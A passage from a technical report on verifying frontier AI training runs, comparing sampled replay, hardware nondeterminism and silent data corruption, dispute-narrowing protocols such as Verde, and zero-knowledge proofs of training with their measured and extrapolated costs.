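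Choi and colleagues suggest saving few checkpoints and creating more on request. The developer would repeat a segment the verifier chooses, saving closely spaced checkpoints, and the verifier would replay part of that segment. This saves storage and reduces the verifier's work, but it can weaken the check. If a segment is divided into 100 parts and only one is false, a verifier who replays one at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

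Liu and Sharma avoid long-term storage almost entirely. At every step, their software records a short fingerprint of the weights, computed by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix. This makes it very hard to alter just a few weights without changing the fingerprint. The software keeps the previous state in memory until it is decided whether to check the step, replays the step immediately if so, and then frees the memory. With 1 per cent of steps checked, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

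However, the replay runs on the trainer's own machines, so the verifier has to trust the program that supervises it. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but it is much less reasonable when the trainer is a state or a large company with skilled engineers and full control of the hardware.

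### Who sees the replayed data

Anyone who replays a segment needs the data in it. Under Jia and colleagues' scheme, the prover publishes hashes of the batches and can keep a private dataset back until the verifier asks for particular batches. This protects less of the data when a run goes through it many times. By their formula, a verifier who checked one step in each of the 200 epochs would see about 40 per cent of the images, and one who checked a ten-step segment in each would see over 99 per cent. If a language model is trained on its data only once, the verifier sees no more than the share it checks, which is 3 per cent in the Llama-sized example.

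The weights are harder to protect. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly the finished model, so a developer who hands over even one late segment gives away its most valuable asset. The protocol of Choi and colleagues gives the verifier all the data, weights and code. They acknowledge that this is a serious obstacle and propose running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Outside the cluster, the verifier would see only hashes.

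*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar plan for checks between states, in which the operator of a data centre sends the whole training transcript to a second, mutually trusted data centre for partial replay. According to *ReplayAudit*, AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the sampled checks inside a protected area of a chip. Everyone then has to trust the chip.

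A shared site would also need about 500 H100s to repeat 3 per cent of the Llama run in the two months or so that the original took. Choi and colleagues add that the verifier's hardware must be able to reproduce segments of the original run, which could be difficult if the developer trained on chips that nobody else can buy.

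## Making a replay match the original run

A verifier who has the same chips, data and settings as the developer may still end up with different weights. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and in computer arithmetic the order can change the total.

A computer that rounds every result to three significant digits can get different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real chips round in binary and keep more digits, but they have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes to 0, whereas 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes to 10⁻⁶.

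Each training step builds on the one before, so small differences grow. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole run, these differences left them with a model almost unrelated to the original.

The order of addition can change wherever the hardware splits up a sum. A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and combines their partial totals, and different types of GPU divide it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU. With deterministic settings switched on, each type gave identical results every time, but the results differed between types.

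Without those settings, even a single chip can produce different results when it repeats the same computation. The usual cause is attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to the others. In its backward pass, many processors contribute to the same gradient, and the fastest software lets each one add its share as soon as it finishes. The finishing order depends on tiny delays that vary between runs. When Qiang and colleagues repeated one backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in the gradients averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention.

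Large runs also add numbers across chips. In tensor parallelism, for example, several chips each do part of a matrix multiplication and then sum their partial results over a fast local network. The communication software selects a method for combining these results, and some methods do not add them in a fixed order.

### Accepting small differences

The simplest remedy is to accept any replay that comes close enough, as Proof-of-Learning does. This gives a dishonest developer some room. Suppose the threshold is a distance of 0.01 and the developer secretly shifts the weights by 0.009, in the same direction, in each of 10,000 segments. Every segment passes, because the verifier always restarts from a recorded checkpoint, but the shifts could add up to a distance of 90. Honest rounding errors of the same size would mostly cancel out if they were independent, leaving a distance of about 0.9.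 (Training could amplify or shrink either figure.)

*TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each mathematical operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication. If two parties' results differ by more than the tolerances allow, they narrow the dispute to a single operation. A coordinator then checks the disputed result against a mathematical limit on rounding error. If that limit is too loose to be useful, a committee votes based on the range of errors seen in practice.

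Tightening the tolerance reduces the room for cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what a prover running a finished model could hide if the verifier accepted approximate matches: secret messages in the output, unreported changes to the software, and extra computations slipped into a batch. Requiring an exact match would expose all of these and let the verifier compare short hashes rather than whole checkpoints.

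### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues get exact matches between different types of GPU. In their scheme, a client pays a company to train a model and can later ask an auditor to repeat the training. The scheme is "optimistic" because the auditor repeats the training only if the client suspects foul play.

The trainer calculates in higher precision than the finished model needs (64-bit for a 32-bit model) and rounds the result of each layer. Results from different chips usually differ only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. This can fail when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3.

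The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded such values, and the auditor copies it. For values far from a boundary, the trainer logs "ignore". If the trainer's chip gets 2.0001 and the auditor's gets 1.9999, both will round to the nearest whole number, 2, but an instruction to round down would turn the auditor's value into 1.

This worked for every pairing of the three GPU types, in training ResNet-50 on small photographs and in fine-tuning the small GPT-2 on Shakespeare. With unoptimised software, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

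The log's size is a bigger problem. For GPT-2 it came to about 20 megabytes per step, and each step covered only 512 tokens. If the log grows with the number of tokens and the size of the layers' outputs, a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B would produce very roughly 100 exabytes, about 2,000 times the 49 petabytes of checkpoints in the earlier example. A developer could regenerate the log for only the segments the verifier picks, but even one segment in 10,000 would need about 10 petabytes. Nearly all of it would be useless, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones.

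A dishonest trainer could also falsify the log. If it knows the auditor's type of GPU, it can find the n values where the auditor will copy its logged rounding, and pick the most convenient of 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues think the danger is limited, because all those models come from the declared data and settings. In their tests, rounding differences changed the model much less than reordering the data did.

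More recent work tries to spare the trainer this burden. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPU round and order their sums during matrix multiplication. They can reproduce the results exactly on an ordinary processor, including in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that large runs use. Cankaya similarly reproduces the outputs of finished models across several Nvidia GPUs, without slowing the original computation. Cankaya's method works only if the software never adds numbers in the order they arrive, but the fast backward pass for attention does add them that way. A developer who wants to replay training exactly therefore still has to change that part of the software.

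### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

When a replay does not match, somebody has to decide whether the trainer or the auditor is right. Srivastava and colleagues have each of them build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints, then search the trees for the first checkpoint that differs. Each comparison halves the range, so ten are enough for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint.

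For a large model, even a single step may be too much for the judge. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, go further and reduce the dispute to one operator. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company that is building a network of GPUs for hire. In their design a client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power settles the matter. For a run of 8,000 steps, it could go like this:

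1. Each trainer has saved a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the referee the hashes. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. Both trainers repeat those 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee compares hashes again.
3. They repeat the disputed 20 steps, saving every step, and the referee finds the step where they part ways.
4. Each trainer sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operator in that step, covering the forward pass, backward pass and update. The referee finds the first operator on which they disagree.
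5. If the trainers used different operators or inputs, the referee checks them against the client's instructions and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee runs that operator.

The final check can involve little work, as the one-weight model shows. Both trainers agree that the prediction is 6 and the error is −3, but one reports a gradient of −18 and the other −20. The referee calculates 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18 and rejects the second trainer's result. In a real model the operator would be much larger, but Arun and colleagues estimate that checking it takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The two trainers repeat 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5 per cent.

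The client gets the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest. If all of them return the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee never checks it. Srivastava and colleagues' scheme likewise needs at least one honest auditor. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers who rent space in the same data centre could also fail in the same way.

Nobody is likely to pay for a second frontier run just to compare it with the first, but the procedure could still settle disputes over sampled segments. If an inspector's replay of a segment disagreed with the developer's record, a third party could find out who was right by checking one operation. This assumes that either the inspector or the developer is honest, which is reasonable if they represent rival states, but the procedure doesn't protect against an inspector who takes bribes.

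### What exact repetition costs

Verde needs honest trainers to get identical results on different hardware. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. Verde's software library, RepOps, makes the results identical by always adding the terms of each sum in the same order, though it still calculates many entries at once. The table shows how much longer training took with RepOps than with standard software, on a single GPU in 32-bit arithmetic.

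| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | Training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama (1 billion) | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama (1 billion) | Training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama (8 billion) | Fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

For large matrix multiplications alone, Arun and colleagues give figures from under 30 to 70 per cent in different parts of their paper. None of these tests resembles a frontier run, which uses thousands of GPUs and lower precision. RepOps cannot yet coordinate the order of addition across several GPUs.

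Determinism adds much less overhead if the verifier can use the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, using software settings that fix the order of addition on that hardware. Each chip processed different data and stored only a slice of the weights, which is called fully sharded data parallelism.

| Length of each text (tokens) | Normal step (ms) | Deterministic step (ms) | Extra time |
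|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 | 540.3 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 | 1,038.0 | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 | 1,222.0 | 8.2% |

Attention accounted for most of the delay. Matrix multiplication added about 0.8 per cent and communication almost nothing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown of the attention backward pass alone at 23 to 82 per cent, rising with the length of the text, though they do not break this range down. The range is consistent with Qiang and colleagues, who found that determinism can cut the speed of this pass by up to 37.9 per cent, making the same work take up to 61 per cent longer.

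Processors spend much of this time waiting. Suppose two processors must each add a share to totals A and B. If both start with A, one has to wait for the other. Starting one on A and the other on B avoids the wait and still fixes the order of additions to each total. Qiang and colleagues use this kind of scheduling to make the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on Nvidia H800s. The gain for a complete model layer, forward and backward, averaged about 5 per cent. The researchers, some of whom work at ByteDance, report a similar gain in internal training on thousands of GPUs.

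Other developers also seem to find the overhead of determinism acceptable. DeepSeek reportedly describes it as minimal in its production training, and Thinking Machines reportedly puts its own at 5 per cent. Nobody outside these companies has checked these claims. Some developers may already accept the overhead for their own reasons, since determinism helps them find out why a run has gone wrong.

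Making tensor parallelism both deterministic and fast remains an unsolved problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method of summing results between chips in one server stops being deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. The deterministic alternatives reduced the network's bandwidth by 64 or 89 per cent. They estimate that the better one could make each step 6 to 10 per cent longer. They say the actual slowdown is probably small, because chips can calculate while they communicate, but they have not tested this on a complete run. They propose writing new software for these sums that adds the results in a fixed order. Sums between servers were deterministic without special settings, although the test involved only two servers.

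### When the hardware makes a mistake

Even with perfect software, an honest run will not always replay exactly, because chips occasionally produce wrong results without warning. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at one event per 10⁴ to 10⁵ GPU-hours, which implies roughly 100 to 1,000 events in a run of 10⁷ GPU-hours. By the earlier estimate, Llama 3.1 405B took about 2.6 × 10⁷ GPU-hours to train, which implies 260 to 2,600 events.

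This rate is uncertain, because it comes from reports by Meta and Google that *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) classes as observations of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. The same paper also cites figures from AI training. Silent errors caused 1.4 per cent of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta was training Llama 3, and Google reported them every week or two while training Gemini. At Google's rate, a two-month run would have four to nine silent errors. These figures include only the errors that somebody noticed, so the true number could be far higher.

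If 100 errors are scattered at random over a run of 10,000 segments, a verifier that checks 300 segments has about the same chance of hitting an error as it had of finding one of the 100 false segments in the earlier example. A rule that rejects any mismatch would therefore probably reject an honest developer. With 1,000 errors, the verifier should expect about 29 mismatches.

The verifier's chips will also make mistakes, but these are easy to deal with. If the first replay was at fault, a second replay on another machine will match the record. If the developer's chip was at fault, every correct replay will disagree with the record at the same point. This error does not affect the checks on later segments, because those start from the recorded weights, which already include it.

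Developers can catch some errors during training. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) deliberately introduced errors into models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest step largely prevented lasting harm. In similar tests on two models with about 0.6 and 1 billion weights, the detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 63 and 71 per cent of errors, with one false alarm in 1,628 error-free steps. When an error affected only ten numbers, the detector caught 41 to 43 per cent. A small error that goes undetected may have little effect on the model's quality, but it will still prevent the replay from matching exactly.

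Any replay scheme therefore needs a rule for honest mismatches, and a dishonest developer will try to exploit it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling hardware errors from deliberate changes as an open problem, since a single altered bit looks the same whether a fault or the developer caused it. Patterns across many errors might help distinguish the two. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* uses three million hours of simulation to work out which kinds of error a faulty GPU tends to produce. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares real faulty machines with healthy ones running the same deterministic training. A verifier could check whether a developer's mismatches resemble the errors found in these studies and come from machines that fail again when tested.

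Forgiving whole segments would be unwise. In the earlier 10-trillion-token example, 100 forgiven segments could hide 100 billion tokens of undeclared training data. Narrowing each mismatch to one operation, as Verde does, leaves much less room for undeclared training. But one operation might update an entire weight matrix, so a developer could use it to insert a different matrix. The rule would also have to limit the size of a forgiven error, and the developer would have to catch larger errors during training and repeat those steps before committing to the results.

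## Zero-knowledge proofs of training steps so far

Replay leaves most of a run unchecked, and whoever does the checking sees some of the data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof can cover every step, so the verifier would almost certainly detect even one false step, and it keeps the data and weights secret. However, the prover has to do a lot of computation. Researchers have mostly built such proofs for inference (running a finished model). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as substantially harder to prove because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries its state from one step to the next.

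### From a training step to a set of equations

Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, which consists of the possible remainders after division by a prime number p. If p is 97, then −18 is the same as 79, and 50 + 60 is 13 because 110 leaves a remainder of 13. Real systems use primes of about 2^254. Arithmetic in a field is exact, so the order of addition never changes the total.

Weights are usually fractions, so the prover multiplies each by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number, a method called fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 100, the weight 2.18 becomes 218 and the input 3 becomes 300. Their product is 65,400, which the prover must divide by 100 to restore the original scale. The result, 654, stands for a prediction of 6.54. Field arithmetic has no rounding operation, so when a division is not exact, the prover supplies the rounded result and the remainder,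 then proves that the two are consistent and that the remainder is small enough.

Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication. A verifier can use Freivalds' algorithm to check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The verifier picks a random vector r, say (2, 5).
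2. It multiplies B by r, which gives (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54).
3. It multiplies A by that result, which gives (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336).
4. It multiplies C by r, which gives (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 50×5) = (148, 336). The results match, so it accepts C.

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 341 and the check would have failed. But a prover who knew r in advance could have replaced the second row of C with (48, 48), which also gives 336. The prover therefore has to commit to C before the verifier picks r. A false product then passes with probability at most 1 in p.

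For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, while computing the product takes only 8. But for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product takes about 1,400 times as many multiplications as the check.

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, which a developer would not want to hand over. With the sumcheck protocol, the verifier needs only commitments to them. Each entry in C is a sum (the entry 43 is 3×5 + 4×7), and the protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few values at a random point.

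1. The prover turns the pair (3, 4) into the straight line a(x) = 3 + x, which equals 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1. In the same way, (5, 7) becomes b(x) = 5 + 2x.
2. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, g(x) = 15 + 11x + 2x².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 15 + 28 = 43.
4. The verifier picks a random x, say 10, and calculates g(10) = 325.
5. The prover uses its commitments to show that a(10) = 13 and b(10) = 25. Their product is 325, so the claim passes.

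A prover who claimed the entry was 44 would need a different polynomial, such as 15 + 12x + 2x². This gives the required total of 44 in the third step but equals 335 at x = 10. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the prover would escape detection with probability at most 2/p.

Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier can also combine all the rows and columns using random numbers, much as in Freivalds' check, so that one sumcheck covers the whole matrix.

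In the example, the verifier learns the values 13 and 25, which reveal something about the matrices. In zero-knowledge versions, the prover hides these values and proves only that they are consistent with each other. The prover can also avoid a live exchange with the verifier by computing the "random" challenges from a hash of everything it has sent so far.

### Nonlinear functions

Models also use functions that cannot be written directly as additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into probabilities. Provers usually handle these functions with a public table of inputs and outputs. The prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used.

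Suppose the table contains the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover's secret values are 3, 1 and 3. The prover commits to how often it used each entry: 0, 1, 0 and 2 times. The following equation then holds:

1/(X+3) + 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) = 1/(X+1) + 2/(X+3)

If one of the secret values were 5, the left side would contain 1/(X+5), and no counts could make the two sides equal for every X. The verifier tests the equation at one random X, using sumcheck because both sides are sums. For input-output pairs, the prover first merges each pair into a single number using another random value.

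A table for softmax would be impossibly large if it listed every input. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input to the exponential into five digits and uses a table of 65,536 entries for each digit. For example, in decimal, e^−3.27 equals e^−3 × e^−0.2 × e^−0.07, so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand.

Even so, lookups can take up most of the proving time. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes proofs that a finished network is robust to small changes in its input. For a network with three layers of only 20 neurons, lookups took 43.6 of the 45.1 seconds of proving time.

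*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a special proof for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The prover commits separately to the sign and the size of each number. ReLU then amounts to multiplying the size by 1 or 0, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same 1 or 0.

### Joining the steps

The commitment to the weights at the end of one step is also the commitment at the start of the next, which links the proofs into a chain. A verifier could check every proof, but a long run would have a great many. With recursion, the verifier only has to check one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can include it in the next proof. The proof of step 2 shows that step 2 was correct and that the proof of step 1 passes its check. The proof of step 3 shows that step 3 was correct and that the proof of step 2 passes, and so on, until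 the last proof covers the entire run.

Kaizen, built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, and *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) both use recursion. In both, the size of the final proof and the time to check it do not depend on the number of training steps. *SUMMER* is designed for recurrent networks, which read a text piece by piece and reuse the same weights each time.

Adding proofs to a chain one at a time is slow because each must wait for the one before. The prover can instead combine them in a tree, joining them in pairs and then joining the results in pairs, so that eight proofs need three rounds rather than seven. The later version of Kaizen tests this approach. *ZKTorch* (2025), a system for proving inference, also combines proofs in parallel, which cuts its proving time by a factor of up to six.

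Sun and colleagues stack the same operation from many layers and training steps and prove all the copies together. The prover can do this in any order once training has produced the values. On one A100, with 64 images per step, proving each operation in turn took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within a step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps reduced it to 0.84. Larger stacks did not reduce proving time further because the chip ran out of memory, but they made checking faster, at 0.19 seconds per step for a stack of 1,024 steps. The verifier's work still grows with the length of the run, and checking a million steps at that rate would take about two days.

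### What researchers have measured

Garg and colleagues (2023) formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training and tested it on logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Later systems cover neural networks, but the largest networks for which researchers have timed a proof of full training have around 10 million weights. According to the IACR (2023), an association of cryptology researchers, an early version of zkDL took less than a minute to prove each training step for a network with 200 million weights. The network reported for the later version has 10 million weights.

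Abbaszadeh and colleagues first reported that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 images per step. Their later version reduced this to 15 minutes, though the proof grew from 1.36 to 1.63 megabytes and the checking time from 103 to 130 milliseconds. Liang and colleagues cite 882 seconds for proving, which matches the later version, and list another 218 seconds for commitments.

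Proofs of fine-tuning have reached much larger models, thanks to a technique called LoRA. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only small additional matrices. For example, each layer of OPT-13B, a Meta language model with 13 billion weights, includes a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, which has about 26 million weights. LoRA can represent the change to this matrix as the product of a 5,120 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 5,120 matrix, which together have only about 82,000 weights.

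Liao and colleagues, whose system is also known as VeriLoRA, proved the forward pass, backward pass and update of one LoRA step on one training example with this model. The proof took 249 seconds on an A100, plus 554 seconds for the commitments. Their protocol proves each step separately and does not join the proofs by recursion. Proving 1,000 such steps would take nearly three days even without the commitments.

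*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims much better results, with 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on texts of 2,048 tokens and a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, produced by recursion. This would be a large advance, but the paper contains long passages on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, so the figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

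Other systems prove training in order to support an audit. In ZKAudit, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then ask it to compute some function of the data and weights and prove the answer. Confidential-DPproof shows that training met a standard of differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence the model. (The table leaves out zkLLMPoT, which proves only a score.)

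| Type | System | Source of figures | Model and number of weights | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | Garg and colleagues' system | Liang and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 30 s |
| Full training | zkDL | Sun and colleagues | Eight-layer network, 10 million | 0.86 s per step | 0.19 s per step |
| Full training | Kaizen | Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million | 15 min per step | 0.13 s in total |
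| Full training | SUMMER | Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million | 70.1 s per step | 0.02 s in total |
| Fine-tuning | zkLoRA (VeriLoRA) | Liao and colleagues | OPT-13B, 13 billion (mostly frozen) | 249 s per step, plus 554 s for commitments | 3.7 s per step |
| Fine-tuning | Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Akgül and colleagues | Language model with LoRA | 17–31 s per step | Under 0.2 s in total |
| Audit | ZKAudit | Liang and colleagues | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 0.006 s |
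| Audit | Confidential-DPproof | Liang and colleagues | Logistic regression, 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours |

Liang and colleagues reran Garg and colleagues' system on their own hardware but took the figures for both audit systems from the original papers. Confidential-DPproof is interactive, so the auditor has to stay online for the full 100 hours.

### How far this is from a frontier run

Llama 3.1 405B has 40,500 times as many weights as the network in the Kaizen tests. If proving time grew in proportion, proving one training step would take 882 × 40,500 seconds, or a little over a year. This estimate assumes the same batch size of 16 images, while a frontier batch has millions of tokens. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe frontier runs with millions of steps.

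This extrapolation is very crude, as applying it to the other systems shows.

| System | Measured proving time per step | Scaled to 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 882 s | 1.1 years |
| SUMMER | 70.1 s | 27 days |
| zkDL | 0.86 s | 9.7 hours |
| zkLoRA, without commitments | 249 s | 2.2 hours |

The zkDL figure of 9.7 hours to prove one step on one chip cannot be right. By the earlier estimate, the Llama run took about 26 million GPU-hours. If it had a million steps, each took 26 GPU-hours, so the proof would require less computing than the step itself. The extrapolation does not account for the size of the batch, which was only 64 small images in the zkDL test. The zkLoRA result is too low for the same reason, and because its proof covers updates to only a small set of additional weights.

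Even with batches of similar size, the number of weights is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because different architectures use each weight a different number of times. In zkDL's test network, each weight is used in one multiplication per image during the forward pass. VGG-11 slides small filters across the image. A filter with nine weights, applied at 1,024 positions, requires 9,216 multiplications and produces 1,024 outputs, each of which then goes through a nonlinear function. This reuse of weights probably explains part of the thousandfold difference between Kaizen and zkDL. Kaizen also has the overhead of recursion.

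The proving time for a language model also depends on the length of the text, because attention compares every token with every other. Going from 512 tokens to 8,192 multiplies the number of softmax values by 256 without adding any weights. Liang and colleagues estimate that softmax already takes up 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time for a forward pass at 512 tokens in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. In their estimates, a model with 104 times as many weights takes only 8.3 times as long to prove.

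A more useful measure is how much longer the proof takes than the training it covers. For an ordinary network like the one in the zkDL test, a training step needs about six operations per weight per example. With 10 million weights and 64 images, that comes to 3.8 billion operations, which an A100 running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed could finish in about 0.00003 seconds. The proof took 0.86 seconds, about 28,000 times as long. A larger batch would lower the ratio at first, because the proving time hardly changed between 16 and 64 images.

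At 28,000 times the cost of training, a proof of the Llama run would cost about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from the governance literature that puts the overhead at roughly 500,000 times, or $30 trillion to $60 trillion. A developer could prove many steps in parallel to finish sooner, but that would not reduce the total computation. Even if zkDL became a thousand times more efficient, the proof would still cost 28 times as much as the training.

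### Fixed-point proofs of floating-point training

Frontier developers train in floating-point arithmetic, which can represent very large and very small values because it adjusts the scale to suit each number. Sun and colleagues used fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps one scale throughout. Their scale was 2^16, so the smallest change they could represent was 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. They also had to keep every value between −32,768 and 32,768, though none of their tests exceeded that range.

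Suppose each optimizer step should add 0.000005 to a weight of about 1. In fixed-point arithmetic at this scale, the change rounds to zero, so the weight is the same after 10,000 steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which can represent changes of about 0.0000001 near 1, the weight rises by roughly 0.05. A finer fixed-point scale would preserve these updates, but it would also make the numbers longer and the lookups more computationally demanding.

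A developer could avoid any mismatch by training in fixed-point arithmetic from the start and releasing the resulting model. The proof would then cover the released model's actual training. But current AI chips do their fastest arithmetic in low-precision floating-point formats, and the model might be worse. Akgül and colleagues report that their fixed-point arithmetic and simplified functions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent. A developer competing to build the best model would be reluctant to accept that increase.

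The other option is to train in floating-point arithmetic and prove a fixed-point version afterwards. As in a long replay, rounding differences would probably leave the fixed-point run with different weights, so the proof would be valid only for a model that the developer never released. The developer could instead restart the fixed-point calculation from the recorded weights at each step and prove that the result was close to the next recorded weights, but this would leave the same room for cheating as approximate replay.

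Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the mismatch for inference but not for training, where they want to prove that the chips carried out a particular sequence of operations. That is stricter than some claims require. If a developer trained and released a model in fixed-point arithmetic, a proof of that training would be good evidence about the model's training data, whatever hardware did the work. For a model trained in floating-point arithmetic, the proof also has to reproduce the chip's rounding. The rounding rules that Badash and colleagues worked out would help, but a proof system would still have to express them as equations in a finite field.

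## A design for proving a frontier pre-training run by sampling

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove floating-point training directly, and to keep this affordable by proving only a small random part of it. Their design, published in June 2026, is the most detailed public plan for a zero-knowledge proof at frontier scale, though nobody has built it. They have timed some components, but most of their figures are calculations for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

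Two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, proved a random sample of training steps, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also sample within each step, so that its proof covers a few thousand entries of each large matrix instead of all of them. Their design applies to pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a fixed body of text. It also assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token. The design would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning.

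### One run from start to finish

1. Before training, the developer publishes the single value described earlier, which commits it to a dataset, starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. The verifier publishes a commitment to a secret random seed.
2. The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves that it did so correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof.
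3. At every later step, the developer's chips hash six tensors in each layer, and the developer publishes the Merkle roots. The six are the layer's input and output, the three inputs to attention (queries, keys and values) and attention's output.
4. When training ends, the verifier signs the completed record and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries the developer has to prove.
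5. The developer loads the stored weights for those steps, repeats the computations on its own GPUs and produces the proofs.

The record is a hash chain, in which each link depends on the one before:

aₜ = H(aₜ₋₁, cₜ, hₜ, t)

Here cₜ is the commitment for step t, and hₜ is a tag from a monitor on the network between the servers. The tag is the only part of the chain that doesn't come from the developer, and it gives the verifier some evidence that real chips did the work. If the developer later changed one step, every link after it would change and the last one would no longer match the verifier's signature.

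The genesis proof ties the commitments to an actual computation. The developer cannot prepare the proof in advance, because the verifier chooses the data after the developer has committed. The proof would cost about $1,000 with a small batch.

Hashing has to be fast because it happens at every step. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the six tensors total about 275 megabytes per layer, or 35 gigabytes over Llama's 126 layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect an H100 to hash 80 to 120 gigabytes per second while training. At 100 gigabytes per second, hashing the tensors for the whole Llama run (about 15.6 trillion tokens, judging by its compute) would keep all 16,384 chips busy for about 45 hours. That is roughly 3 per cent of the run, and some of the hashing would overlap with training, so their estimates of the slowdown look reasonable.

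The developer can also commit to limits at the start. For total compute, each step's proof carries a running count:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, with F(t) ≤ the limit

If each step takes 3.8×10^20 operations and the limit is 5×10^25, the developer can prove 131,578 steps but not the next one. A running count normally requires a proof of every step, since each value builds on the previous one. When the developer proves only a sample of steps, the verifier has to rely on the committed specification for the operations per step and on the network monitor for the number of steps.

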